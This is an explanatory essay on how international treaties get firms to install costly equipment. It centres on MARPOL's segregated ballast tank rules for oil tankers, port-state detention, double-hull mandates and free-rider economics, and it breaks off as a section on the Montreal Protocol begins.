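# How international regimes secure compliance with costly mandated equipment

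## Why costly equipment with shared benefits goes uninstalled

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker needs ballast water to sail safely. Until the 1950s, crews pumped sea water into some of the emptied cargo tanks and washed out the others, and the oil clinging to the tank walls mixed with the water. On an average tanker, this residue came to about 400 tons a voyage, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. Captains emptied the mixture into the sea before they reached port, and the world's tankers together discharged a million tons or more of oil a year this way. Crude oil can float a long way, so oil discharged far offshore killed seabirds and washed up on beaches in countries that had nothing to do with the voyage.

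Segregated ballast tanks (SBT) hold only ballast water, so the ballast never mixes with oil. For a tanker built around 1980, they cost about $5 million and added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. By Mitchell's account, they brought the owner no economic benefit. People on distant coasts benefited but paid the owner nothing. An owner who installed the tanks voluntarily would have taken on a cost that every competitor avoided.

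Several international rules oblige firms to buy expensive equipment that mostly benefits other people. Treatment systems that kill organisms in ships' ballast water are one example, and security hardware on AI chips, which so far exists mainly as a proposal, would be another. No world government can order firms to install the equipment, so separate states must require it, and each has its own reasons to leave that to the others.

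### The free-rider problem

A cleaner ocean is a public good, which means that everyone enjoys it, including those who did nothing to produce it. Mitchell (1994) writes in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* that tanker operators had "few incentives" to provide it. The same is true of the states that might regulate them, and a small example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose there are 100 equal states. If one state makes its fleet install the equipment, the state bears a cost of 10 and produces benefits of 50, spread evenly, so that each state receives 0.5. The world as a whole gains 40, but the state that installs loses 9.5. The table shows one state's net result, depending on how many of the other 99 install.

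| Other states that install | Result if this state installs | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.5 | 0 |
| 49 | 15 | 24.5 |
| 99 | 40 | 49.5 |

If all 100 states install, each gains 40. But in every row a state does 9.5 better by staying out, so no state installs alone, and each has just as much reason to free ride when it expects the others to install.

A partial agreement has the same problem. Twenty states acting together would only break even (20 × 0.5 = 10). With 60 members, each member gains 20, while each of the 40 outsiders gains 30 without installing the equipment, so any member would gain more by leaving.

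The example is a version of the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that all of them dislike. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) contrasts it with a coordination game, in which each player wants to do whatever the others are doing. Agreements on coordination problems need little enforcement. Agreements on a prisoners' dilemma do need it, and no third party can supply it between countries. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that nobody can force a country to sign. A treaty therefore has to be what Barrett calls "self-enforcing", meaning that states must find it in their own interest to join, stay in and do what they promised.

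Game theorists have proved that if states interact repeatedly and are patient enough, they can in principle sustain any feasible agreement by threatening to stop cooperating when another cheats. Barrett doubts that this standard reply helps much, because the proof assumes that the parties cannot renegotiate after someone cheats, and in practice they can and often do. Once he allows for renegotiation among three or more players, full cooperation may be out of reach.

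Punishment also costs the punisher something. In the example, one defector deprives the other 99 states of 49.5 in total, but each loses only 0.5. A state acting in its own interest would spend no more than 0.5 to make the defector comply, while the defector would comply only if it faced a loss of more than 9.5.

Real states are not equal, which can help or hinder regulation. A country with long beaches and few ships may value clean water at far more than 0.5, perhaps enough to push for rules by itself. But in Mitchell's case study of tankers, the countries with strong shipping interests had little desire to regulate oil transport, and those with strong environmental interests had little ability to do so.

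### Two kinds of standard, and two measures of success

Governments can regulate oil pollution with an **equipment standard**, which requires a specified device or design such as segregated ballast tanks, or a **performance standard**, which limits a result and leaves the method open. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, contains both. It sets tank requirements and also forbids a tanker outside coastal zones to discharge more than 60 litres of oil per mile.

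An equipment standard gives a firm a nearly yes-or-no choice, since a ship either has the required tanks or lacks them. Under a performance standard, the firm also decides how far to exceed the limit. The economist Heyes (2000) explains in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, that once a firm has decided to break an emission limit, it considers only how much each further unit of pollution adds to its expected penalty. A large flat fine may therefore persuade some firms to comply but do nothing to restrain the rest.

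Compliance means doing what a rule says, while effectiveness means solving the problem the rule was made for. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) defines effectiveness a little more modestly, as the degree to which a rule brings about the desired change in behaviour, and warns against inferring one from the other. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties had nearly perfect compliance on paper because governments set the total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified even its reported catches. When the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet successor states came into full compliance with many environmental treaties because their factories had stopped running.

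Barrett similarly cautions that the good overall record of treaty compliance has several possible explanations. Governments may have a real custom of keeping promises, they may sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway, or the obligations may be too weak to tempt anyone to break them.

This doubt applies less to equipment rules, since few owners would spend $5 million on tanks that earn them nothing unless something made them. The weakness of equipment rules is instead that a ship can comply fully by carrying every required device, even if some of them are broken or switched off.

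Official figures can overstate compliance. Heyes points out that "compliant" is usually the default label, meaning only that the agency has not shown a violation. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, the audit body of the United States Congress, estimated that only 3 per cent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

### Flag states, port states and host states

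The **flag state** is the country where a ship is registered. It has primary responsibility for the ship's condition and, in principle, exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state sets its own conditions for registration and must exercise effective control over the ships it registers.

The convention also calls for a "genuine link" between ship and state, but this has given other countries little leverage. In *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, an address by the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, Heidar (2026) describes two cases in which the Tribunal refused to let a country disregard a ship's nationality because it saw no such link. Critics think these rulings shelter "flags of convenience", registries open to foreign-controlled ships, and let ships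 of the shadow fleet, which evade sanctions or safety rules, register in states that are unable or unwilling to supervise them. Heidar answers that the Tribunal decided only whether other states may ignore a ship's nationality, and left open what else might follow when a flag state has no real capacity to control its ships.

The **port state** is the country whose port a foreign ship enters. It has a much stronger legal position than a country the ship merely passes, because ports lie in internal waters, where the coastal state is sovereign. As Heidar notes, freedom of navigation does not include a right to leave port. A port state can therefore inspect a foreign ship and, if the ship fails the inspection, detain it until the owner corrects the faults.

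Some equipment never enters a foreign port, where another state could inspect it. The **host state** is the country where an inspected facility, such as a nuclear plant, stands. Foreign inspectors can reach the plant only with the host's consent, so the state best placed to help them may also have something to hide.

Two United Nations agencies write many of the rules discussed here. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is responsible for the safety and security of international shipping and for preventing pollution from ships. It has 176 member states, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) helps 193 countries cooperate on air transport, including on common technical standards. Governments are responsible for enforcement, and ICAO calls the interpretation and implementation of its standards "a sovereign regulatory responsibility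 of state authorities".

### When an operator installs

From the operator's side the decision is simpler than the diplomacy. Let *C* be the full cost of the equipment to the operator and *b* whatever private benefit it brings, such as lower running costs. Let *p* be the chance of being caught without it, and *L* the loss that follows if caught. The operator installs when

*C* − *b* ≤ *pL*

that is, when the net cost of obeying is no more than the expected cost of disobeying. Heyes sets out the core of this condition, without a separate term for private benefit, and traces the approach to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, which treats a fine as one more cost of doing business. The condition assumes an operator who maximises profit and is indifferent to risk, as Heyes (1998), an earlier review, makes explicit. A cautious owner would install somewhat sooner, and so would one who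 simply dislikes breaking the law.

In the tanker example, leaving aside the small voyage costs, *C* is $5 million and *b* is zero. If an owner has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the loss from being caught has to reach $50 million before the tanks are worth buying. If detection is certain, a $5 million loss is enough. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, no amount of inspection will make the tanks worth buying.

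Owners also differ in their costs, so a rule rarely gets all of them to install the equipment. Those for whom *C* − *b* is below *pL* install it, and the others take the risk. Each mechanism that governments use to get equipment installed mainly changes one of these terms.

**Deadlines and cost-sharing act on *C*.** An owner who knows a deadline years ahead can order the equipment with a new ship or fit it during planned maintenance, which is likely to be cheaper than a rushed job. A common deadline also makes competitors pay at about the same time, so an owner who installs the equipment loses less business to those who have not. *International Maritime Organization (IMO)*, from REMPEC, the regional centre for marine pollution emergencies in the Mediterranean, similarly describes IMO's aim as a "level playing-field" on which operators cannot ease their finances by cutting corners. Cost-sharing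 acts more directly because someone else pays part of the bill.

**Certification and inspection affect *p*.** What a crew does in mid-ocean is hard to observe, which Hassler, in *Accidental Versus Operational Oil Spills from Shipping in the Baltic Sea*, gives as a reason operators may be tempted to save money by ignoring the rules. But inspectors can still find that equipment is missing when the ship reaches port. If each port call carried an independent 20 per cent chance of detection, the chance of catching the ship within ten calls would be about 89 per cent. An official or surveyor can also stop the violation before the ship sails by refusing to certify it without its tanks.

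But operators can lower *p* again. Heyes describes firms that invest in "uninspectability", for instance by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to come across the dirty one. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage this spending, while more thorough inspections encourage designs that are easier to check. The number of inspections alone is therefore a poor guide to *p*.

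**Detention and refusal of access act on *L*.** Fines are limited because legislatures cap them, very large ones look unfair when they fall on the few who are caught, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Some large companies exploit this last limit by placing their riskiest activities in subsidiaries with few assets. A port state that detains a ship does not have to collect any money, because the owner loses the ship's earnings for every day it is idle. An owner whose ships no major port will admit has very little business left.

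Some evidence from domestic regulation suggests that operators respond to *p* and *L*. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution in the United States reduced statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants reacted almost as strongly as the fined plant, apparently because the fine changed their view of the regulator. An additional fine also reduced violations far more than an additional inspection did, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The effect on ships is probably smaller, because the US regulator was backed by courts and the firms could not change their nationality.

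### Why governments enforce too little

The compliance condition takes *p* and *L* as given, but governments have to produce them by paying inspectors, going to court and putting up with complaints from their own shipping industry. A flag state that polices its fleet properly bears all of this and receives only its share of the cleaner sea. In the example with 100 states, a flag state that forces its owners to install the equipment pays 10 and gets back 0.5, and the cost of enforcement is extra. It may also lose ships, because an owner who finds one registry too strict can move to another. The diffuse benefit therefore leaves the operator with no reason to buy the equipment and the operator's government with little reason to insist.

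A treaty binds only the states that join, so a government can also stay out, and a member can usually withdraw after giving notice. Barrett concludes that participation is harder to enforce than compliance. If members can credibly threaten a loss large enough to keep a state from leaving, the same threat will also deter smaller breaches. If they cannot, negotiators tend to settle for obligations so light that every state signs. The parties then comply but still free ride, because the treaty requires too little of them.

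Port states can enforce the rules when a flag state is reluctant to. They can inspect a ship in port without the flag state's cooperation, and many have their own beaches to protect. Ehlers, in a set of notes on enforcement at sea, describes the port state as an "agent" or "trustee" acting for the community of states, or for the flag state that should have done the work. But the port state still pays its own inspectors, and a port that turns away bad ships may lose cargo to a neighbour that accepts them.

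## Oil tankers: equipment rules compared with discharge limits

MARPOL required the same tankers to obey both discharge limits and equipment rules. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, compared how well they obeyed each set and found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules. Operators had strong economic reasons to disobey both sets, and both covered the same countries over the same years. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference to how governments designed the rules.

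Tanker owners complied more with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the equipment was expensive and earned them nothing, while carefully observing the limits could save them money.

### What the treaty required

The 400 tons of residue from each voyage were only about 0.4 per cent of an average tanker's 100,000-ton cargo. Mitchell explains in the 1995 case study that crews pumped the residue overboard because this was the cheapest way to get rid of it.

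MARPOL sets three limits on oil discharges from tankers. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, a tanker may discharge only "clean ballast", meaning water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere it may discharge up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, its total oil discharge may not exceed 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

The limit for the whole voyage is by far the strictest. It allows the 100,000-ton ship to discharge about 6.7 tons, so a crew that used to dump 400 tons has to keep more than 98 per cent of it on board. Under the 60-litre limit alone, the same ship could discharge all 400 tons over roughly 7,800 miles, less than the distance from the Persian Gulf to northern Europe round the Cape.

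A crew could meet the limits mostly by working carefully. It collected the oily washings in one tank, waited for the oil to float to the top, pumped out the water underneath and loaded the next cargo on top of what remained. Oil companies had helped propose limits of this kind because they thought earlier rules were impossible to obey. The amended *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954), which predated MARPOL, already contained the 60-litre limit and a cap on the total discharge for each ballast voyage.

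The equipment rules cover segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing (COW), in which the crew cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of sea water. The crude dissolves much of the residue, which then goes ashore with the cargo. The equipment a large tanker must have depends on when it was built.

| Large tankers built | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| Before 1980 | SBT or COW |
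| 1980 to 1982 | SBT |
| After 1982 | SBT and COW |

By Mitchell's figures, careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage in oil that would otherwise have gone overboard. Segregated tanks cost $5 million plus $1,500 a voyage. If a tanker makes ten voyages a year for 20 years, that comes to $26,500 a voyage, ignoring interest, which makes careful operation $43,500 a voyage cheaper.

Most shipping states objected that the discharge limits could protect the sea equally well for less money. They accepted segregated ballast tanks largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Mitchell agrees that tankers would have stopped almost all of their oil pollution if every crew had obeyed the discharge limits.

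### What tankers did

Mitchell (1994) calls the discharge limits "a failed strategy" and the equipment standards "a successful strategy" in the chapter titles of *Intentional oil pollution at sea*. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report his finding that tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times as much oil as the law allowed between 1954 and 1978. Owners installed segregated tanks once the treaty required them, and the paper quotes Mitchell as calling compliance "almost perfect".

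The first result measures how far ships exceeded a limit, and the second measures how many ships had the required equipment. If the multiples refer to the 1/15,000 limit, a ship carrying 100,000 tons was discharging between 20 and 200 tons a voyage, compared with 400 tons if its crew made no effort to reduce discharges. The discharge limits could therefore have kept a good deal of oil out of the sea even though ships exceeded them.

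### Why owners broke a rule that saved money

The $17,000 was a saving for the voyage as a whole, and much of it did not go to the people who had to do the work. Many tankers belonged to independent owners, who carried oil for an oil company for a fee. If the crew spent extra hours separating oil from water, the owner had to pay for that time even though the oil company kept the recovered oil.

In the compliance condition, *C* − *b* ≤ *pL*, an independent owner faced the cost *C* but received little of the private benefit *b*. Mitchell reports that oil companies, as cargo owners, were especially keen on the 1/15,000 limit because it forced independent owners to save oil they would otherwise have thrown away.

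An oil company that ran its own ships paid for the labour and kept the oil, so its fleet should have complied with discharge limits more often. But the captain made the decision at sea, and may have cared more about arriving on time.

### Transparency

Excess discharges are hard to prove because someone has to see the slick, trace it to a particular ship and, for the 60-litre limit, estimate how much oil the ship released per mile. The 1/15,000 limit is easier to check, because a tanker that arrives to load with completely clean tanks has almost certainly put its residue in the sea. But the check has to happen in the oil-exporting country, which wants to load the ship and whose beaches may be thousands of miles from the slick.

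Segregated tanks are part of the ship's structure, so surveyors can check for them during construction, and inspectors can check for them in any port at any time.

| Rule | How a state could detect a violation | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ballast near coasts | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detected it |
| 60 litres per mile | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the flag state |
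| 1/15,000 of capacity | Inspection in oil-exporting ports | Courts of the detecting state or the flag state |
| SBT and COW | Inspection in any port or during construction | Courts of the detecting state, which could also detain the ship |

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A captain can save $10,000 in time and labour by pumping oily water overboard, and the chance that anyone will catch and punish the ship is 0.1 per cent. The expected penalty equals the gain only if

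0.001 × *L* = $10,000, so *L* = $10 million.

Deterring a single illegal discharge would require a fine of $10 million, twice the price of a set of segregated tanks, and few courts would impose it. If governments spent enough on patrols to make detection ten times as likely, the necessary fine would still be $1 million.

A ship without the required tanks can be caught at any port call because the violation, unlike an oil slick, persists between ports. At the 20 per cent chance of detection per call assumed earlier, about nine in ten such ships would be caught within ten calls.

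### Credible sanctions

Detecting a discharge did not guarantee a penalty. When a patrol caught a ship exceeding 60 litres per mile, only the flag state's courts could prosecute, except in some cases that other courts could hear. The flag state had the weak incentives described in the previous section. In other courts, prosecutors still had to prove what had happened at sea, and the fines were usually small.

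Under MARPOL, a port state that found a ship without its equipment could detain it until it no longer threatened the marine environment. Mitchell, quoted by Downs and colleagues, put the operator's cost at about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. At that rate, an owner would lose as much as the tanks cost only after 250 days. But the owner would still have to fix the ship before it could leave, so the lost earnings would come on top of the cost of the tanks.

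Detention was also a more credible threat than a $10 million fine. It was mild enough that officials would use it, and it penalized the ship that had broken the rule.

### Existing infrastructure

A rule is also easier to enforce if governments can use existing inspectors to check it. Surveyors were inspecting ships for safety long before MARPOL. Some worked for flag states and others for classification societies, private bodies that survey ships and often issue certificates on a flag state's behalf. These surveyors could add ballast tanks to their inspections.

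The treaty then gave port inspectors a certificate to check. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, ships under MARPOL had to pass a survey and obtain an International Oil Pollution Prevention Certificate, which new ships had to carry by 2 October 1983 and other ships by 2 October 1984. An inspector already on board for another reason could read it in a few minutes. A tanker without one risked being detained or barred from the port.

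Enforcing the discharge limits required governments to pay every year for aircraft and patrol boats to monitor large areas of sea, or for new inspection programmes in oil-exporting ports. Crews also needed reception facilities for oily residue that they could not reload, and Mitchell's book devotes a chapter to whether governments built them.

### Prevention instead of deterrence

The equipment rules mostly prevented owners from committing violations, rather than deterring them with the threat of later punishment. An owner who wanted a new tanker without segregated tanks had to find a shipyard willing to build it and a surveyor willing to certify it before the ship earned anything, whereas a crew that wanted to break the discharge limits only had to open a valve. In his article on differences among states and firms, Mitchell writes that the equipment rules "coerced compliance by preventing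 most violations and deterring the rest".

Prevention also reduces the number of decisions that can go wrong. In the example of ten voyages a year for 20 years, the discharge limits depend on 200 separate decisions by crews at sea, while the equipment rule depends on one at the shipyard. Once the owner has paid $5 million for the tanks, nothing the crew does can recover it. The remaining temptation is the $1,500 a voyage, although crews had much stronger reasons to leave later equipment switched off.

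Regulators still have reason to penalise pollution itself, because a careless crew can cause a spill even when the ship's tanks are faultless. *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement*, a study of the U.S. Coast Guard's work on oil spills, derives a theoretically optimal scheme that combines penalties for the amount spilled with penalties for violations that inspectors find before a spill.

### Enforcement or management?

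Scholars of international law have drawn different lessons from this case because they disagree about why states break treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that most violations are not deliberate. Governments do not continually recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, since policy analysis is expensive and bureaucracies follow routines. An official who proposes to ignore a treaty has to persuade colleagues who normally follow it. States also help write the treaties they sign, so the obligations usually fit their interests to some extent.

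On this view, states usually fall short because the rules are ambiguous, because they lack money or skilled staff, or because of social or economic changes beyond the government's control. The remedies are therefore clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective. The Chayeses adopt a tendency to comply as a working assumption because it is more useful to people trying to improve treaties. They say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance.

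Like Barrett, Downs and colleagues doubt that a good compliance record means much if the treaties were easy to comply with. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, which may have switched to easier music. They measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments.

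They illustrate this with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to lower it. The deeper the cut, the more each country can gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. With the numbers they choose, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent is stable if a cheater faces two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut larger than about 37 per cent.

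The real examples are suggestive but less exact. Most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, so its good record may be weak evidence of how to secure costly cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set deep limits on warships but had no effective enforcement, and Japan broke it systematically and often secretly. One Japanese battleship weighed almost twice its announced figure, which confusion about the treaty's wording cannot explain.

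Downs and his co-authors treat the tankers as evidence for their own argument, because the equipment rule was expensive, owners had strong reasons to break it, and compliance became almost perfect only when ports could detain ships. They do not raise the same objection against Mitchell, that tanker owners complied because the equipment rules were shallow.

The objection is stronger for older ships. Owners of large tankers built before 1980 could choose crude oil washing, which recovers oil that would otherwise stay on the tank walls. The recovered oil may have covered part of the system's cost. Some of the industry also supported the 1973 convention. IMO quotes an oil companies' forum that in 1974 welcomed the convention, including its equipment and design requirements, as "an historic and major step forward".

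The Chayeses' explanation does not fit the tanker owners well. A limit of 60 litres per mile is not ambiguous. Incapacity does not explain the violations either, because owners who could afford $5 million for tanks could surely have spared a few hours for careful work. The explanation fits the governments better, since many coastal states could not patrol the open ocean, and ports without reception facilities made it harder for crews to obey. The Chayeses were also writing about states, while the violators here were mostly private firms, which have fewer diplomatic reasons to keep a promise.

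Distinguishing sanctions against states from sanctions against individual ships resolves part of the disagreement. In a passage that Downs and his co-authors quote, Mitchell doubts that states can enforce a treaty by breaking it in return, because this also hurts states that have complied. If Britain responded to a polluting tanker by letting its own tankers pollute, the oil would damage everyone's beaches. If a British port detains the tanker instead, its owner bears the cost. Sanctions between states can therefore be clumsy and rare, as the Chayeses say, even though sanctions against individual ships work well.

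### Other explanations for the difference

The United States may deserve some of the credit that Mitchell gives to the design of the rules. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how the United States replaced Britain as the country pressing hardest for regulation, with a much stronger commitment to environmental protection and far more power to influence others. The U.S. Naval Institute (1976) reported that American regulations already applied some provisions of the 1973 convention to foreign tankers entering US ports, before the Senate had considered the convention. Owners who wanted to keep trading with the United States therefore had reason to meet such rules whatever other countries did.

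American pressure grew at the same time as the rules changed, which weakens any simple comparison of the years before and after 1978. This matters less for Mitchell's main comparison, because the equipment rules and discharge limits applied in the same years. The United States may have pushed harder on equipment than on discharges, but if it did, one likely reason is that a port state can check a ship's tanks without help from other states. American power and the type of rule probably reinforced each other.

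The tanker market is harder to dismiss, because it may have made segregated tanks less of a burden than their price suggests. Owners had ordered too many ships in the early 1970s, and for much of the 1980s the world had more tankers than it needed. Segregated tanks take up space that could carry oil, but losing that space costs little when ships are sailing half empty or lying idle. Some owners may even have liked a rule that reduced the capacity of all their competitors.

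However, the weak market probably also weakened the main sanction, because a day in detention costs a ship less when it is earning less. Compliance stayed high anyway. Weak demand also gave owners little reason to replace old ships, which faced the easier rule. Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* cites a European Commission report that 29 per cent of the world's oil tankers were more than 20 years old in 1991. The large ones could comply with crude oil washing alone, so almost perfect compliance did not mean that almost every tanker had segregated tanks.

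High compliance also doesn't prove that less oil reaches the sea, though the physical case for the tanks is strong. The US National Academies estimated in the early 2000s that routine tank washing on all crude carriers with segregated tanks or double hulls released 95 tons of oil a year, less than a quarter of what one average tanker once discharged on one voyage. The calculation assumes about 1,190 such ships, each discharging 6,000 cubic metres of wash water a year with 15 parts of oil per million. Because it relies on tanker industry estimates rather than measured discharges, and assumes that crews kept to the 15 parts per million, the figure is better evidence of what the design can achieve than of what every ship did.

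Mitchell studied only one treaty and one industry. The equipment rules were easier to check than the discharge limits, carried stronger sanctions, cost less to administer and did more to prevent violations before they happened. Because the equipment rules had all four advantages at once, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, or whether three would have been enough. Tankers are also unusually easy to regulate. They are too large to hide, they have to enter foreign ports to earn money, and their required tanks are part of the hull. It would have been much harder to catch an owner whose equipment was small, easy to remove or never left the country.

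## How costly mandates are adopted and who pays

Most shipping states thought segregated ballast tanks were an unwarranted expense, but in 1978 they agreed to require them. The tanks are easy to inspect, but that does not explain why these states agreed. If anything, easy inspection gives a government more reason to oppose a rule its shipowners will have to pay for, because it can expect other countries to enforce the rule well.

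Two things made such rules easier to accept. A large importing country was ready to act alone, so refusing to agree would not have kept the old rules in place. Shipowners could also pass much of the cost on to customers, as long as their competitors had to pay it too.

### Double hulls

A double hull has a second steel skin inside the outer one, with a gap of up to two metres between them. If the ship runs aground or another ship hits it, the damage may stop short of the cargo. Double hulls therefore address accidental spills, unlike segregated tanks, which address the oil that crews discharge on purpose.

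Mitchell found that when governments negotiated the 1978 changes to MARPOL, the American proposal for double hulls made segregated tanks the cheaper compromise. At $5 million a ship, segregated tanks were a bad deal compared with no new rule, but they looked much better than double hulls or a separate American rule for every tanker entering an American port. The United States could credibly threaten to impose its own rule because it needed nobody's consent to set conditions of entry. It also got some protection against accidents. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) explains that the 1978 changes required owners to place the ballast tanks where they would help shield the cargo in a collision or grounding.

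In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA 90), which required double hulls on new tankers trading with the United States and set dates for excluding older tankers without them. That November the United States asked IMO to require double hulls internationally. Owners who wanted to carry oil to America now needed double hulls whatever IMO decided, and MARPOL's parties agreed to a similar rule in 1992.

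| Date | Rule | Main requirement for larger tankers |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | MARPOL protocol | Segregated tanks in protective positions on new ships |
| 1990 | OPA 90 | Double hulls on new ships; most single hulls out of US waters by 2010, the rest by 2015 |
| 1992 | MARPOL regulations 13F and 13G | Double hull or equivalent on ships ordered after 6 July 1993; older ships to convert or retire at 25 or 30 years |
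| 2001 | Revision after the Erika spill | Most remaining single hulls out by 2015 |
| 2003 | Revision after the Prestige spill | Oldest type out by 2005, most others by 2010 |

The American and international timetables for phasing out single-hulled tankers did not match, so a ship too old for the United States could keep working elsewhere. The Erika was 24 years old when it broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. The Prestige was 26 when it sank off north-western Spain in November 2002 and spilled about three times as much. Under the OPA 90 schedule, a single-hulled tanker of its size had to stop calling at ordinary US ports at 23, but the international rules still allowed the Prestige to sail past Spain at 26.

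Europe then followed the American example. After the tanker Erika sank, the European Commission proposed phasing out single-hulled tankers on a timetable close to the American one, and governments at IMO brought their own deadlines forward. In 2003 the European Union barred single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports, and within months IMO brought its deadlines forward again.

Estimates from the 1990s commonly put the extra cost of building a tanker with a double hull at 10 to 20 per cent. The US Coast Guard concluded that no structural retrofit for existing ships was both technologically and economically feasible. The National Research Council reported this finding but did not check it. The cost to owners of old tankers therefore came mainly from retiring them early.

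From a theoretical analysis of 36 vessels, the council estimated that replacing an all-single-hull fleet with double-hulled vessels would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings and cut the volume spilled in such accidents by two-thirds. US waters had no spill above a million gallons between 1991 and 1995, but the council declined to credit the double-hull rule because the phase-out of single hulls had barely begun.

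### What segregated tanks cost per barrel

The price of segregated tanks looks very different when spread over the oil that a tanker carries. Assume that the tanks last 20 years, that the owner pays 8 per cent interest, and that the ship makes six voyages a year with 1.5 million barrels each. The yearly payment on $5 million is

$5,000,000 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ≈ $509,000.

Spread over nine million barrels a year, that comes to 5.66 cents a barrel. The extra $1,500 a voyage adds 0.1 cents, for a total of about 5.8 cents. With oil at $20 a barrel, the tanks would add 0.3 per cent to its price.

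The cost per barrel depends on the size of the ship. A cargo of 1.5 million barrels weighs about 200,000 tons, twice the load of Mitchell's average tanker. If the tanks cost the same in total on a 100,000-ton ship, they would cost about 12 cents a barrel. Under the original assumptions, a double hull that added $12 million to the price of a large tanker would cost about 14 cents a barrel.

Even a few cents a barrel can ruin a tanker owner whose competitors don't have to pay it. Suppose the going rate for a voyage is $1 a barrel, of which 10 cents is profit, and tanks that keep ballast water separate from oil add 6 cents to the owner's costs. An oil company can hire any tanker for $1, so it has no reason to pay $1.06 for one with separate tanks. An owner who installs them voluntarily loses more than half the profit.

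If every tanker bears the same cost, the oil company has no cheaper ship to hire, and the rate can rise towards $1.06. Buyers will hardly reduce their orders, since freight is a small part of what they pay for oil. Oil users then pay most of the cost, and many of them live in importing countries whose beaches the rule protects. A state with a large fleet can therefore accept a uniform rule that it would never impose on its own ships alone. A uniform rule also gives owners less reason to move to another registry.

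Shipowners can take years to pass the cost on, however. When there are too many ships, an owner who has already paid for the tanks will accept any rate that covers the running costs. Rates rise to cover the tanks when trade needs new ships and nobody will order one at the old rate. The tanker surplus of the 1980s probably left much of the early cost with shipowners.

Exemptions for existing ships slow the process further. A tanker from the 1970s that could use crude oil washing instead of segregated tanks competed for the same cargoes as a new ship that had to have both. An owner with a young fleet may therefore welcome a rule that forces competitors to scrap their older ships.

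### When a standard tips

Owners need their competitors to face the same rule, but no treaty can force every state to join. Barrett argues that a technical standard can get round this problem. Once enough important ports require a design, owners who lack it lose so much business that they gain by adopting it, even if their own governments do not require it. The rule then spreads without anyone having to punish states that stay out. Barrett (2016) makes the general point in slides on climate agreements that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

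An example with invented earnings shows where the tipping point might lie. A tanker earns $5 million a year before paying for segregated tanks, which cost about $518,000 a year on the assumptions above. Ports that handle a share *s* of its trade start to turn away ships without the tanks. The owner can replace half of the lost earnings by going elsewhere. Installing the tanks pays if

*s* × 0.5 × $5 million > $518,000, so *s* > 21 per cent.

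Below that share the owner does better to avoid the strict ports. Above it, the owner installs the tanks.

Ports also face a tipping point. A port that requires the design when only a tenth of tankers have it turns away nine in ten and may lose the cargo to a neighbour, but it loses very little once nine-tenths have it. Each owner who adopts the design reduces the trade the next port would lose by requiring it, and each port that requires it gives more owners a reason to adopt.

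The argument holds only if the first mover is a country whose ports owners cannot afford to avoid, as the United States was. A small port acting first would not have the same effect. Inspectors must also be able to tell whether a ship has the design, and the equipment must stay with the ship, so that a ship that meets the rule in one port meets it in all of them.

Tipping can stall if owners can run two fleets. In the example, an owner who could replace 90 per cent of the lost earnings at lenient ports would not install the tanks even if every other port required them. The years between OPA 90 and the Prestige fit this pattern, when newer ships went to the United States and older ones traded in Europe and elsewhere.

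An industry can also converge on a design that is not the best one. The 1992 MARPOL rules allowed a "mid-deck" tanker, described in the University of Oregon's database of environmental agreements, with double sides and an extra deck inside the cargo tanks but no double bottom. The deck keeps the pressure of the oil at or below that of the sea outside, so if the bottom tears, water should push in before much oil gets out. OPA 90 did not accept the design for large tankers. Whatever the design's merits, an owner who built one would have met the international rule but lost the American market, and few if any owners took that risk.

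### The Montreal Protocol: payments and trade limits

Ports can exclude a ship, but many costly obligations apply to factories, which stay in one place. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, addressed this by paying poorer countries to join and restricting trade with countries that stayed out. It started with 24 countries in 1987. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every United Nations member later ratified it, developed countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

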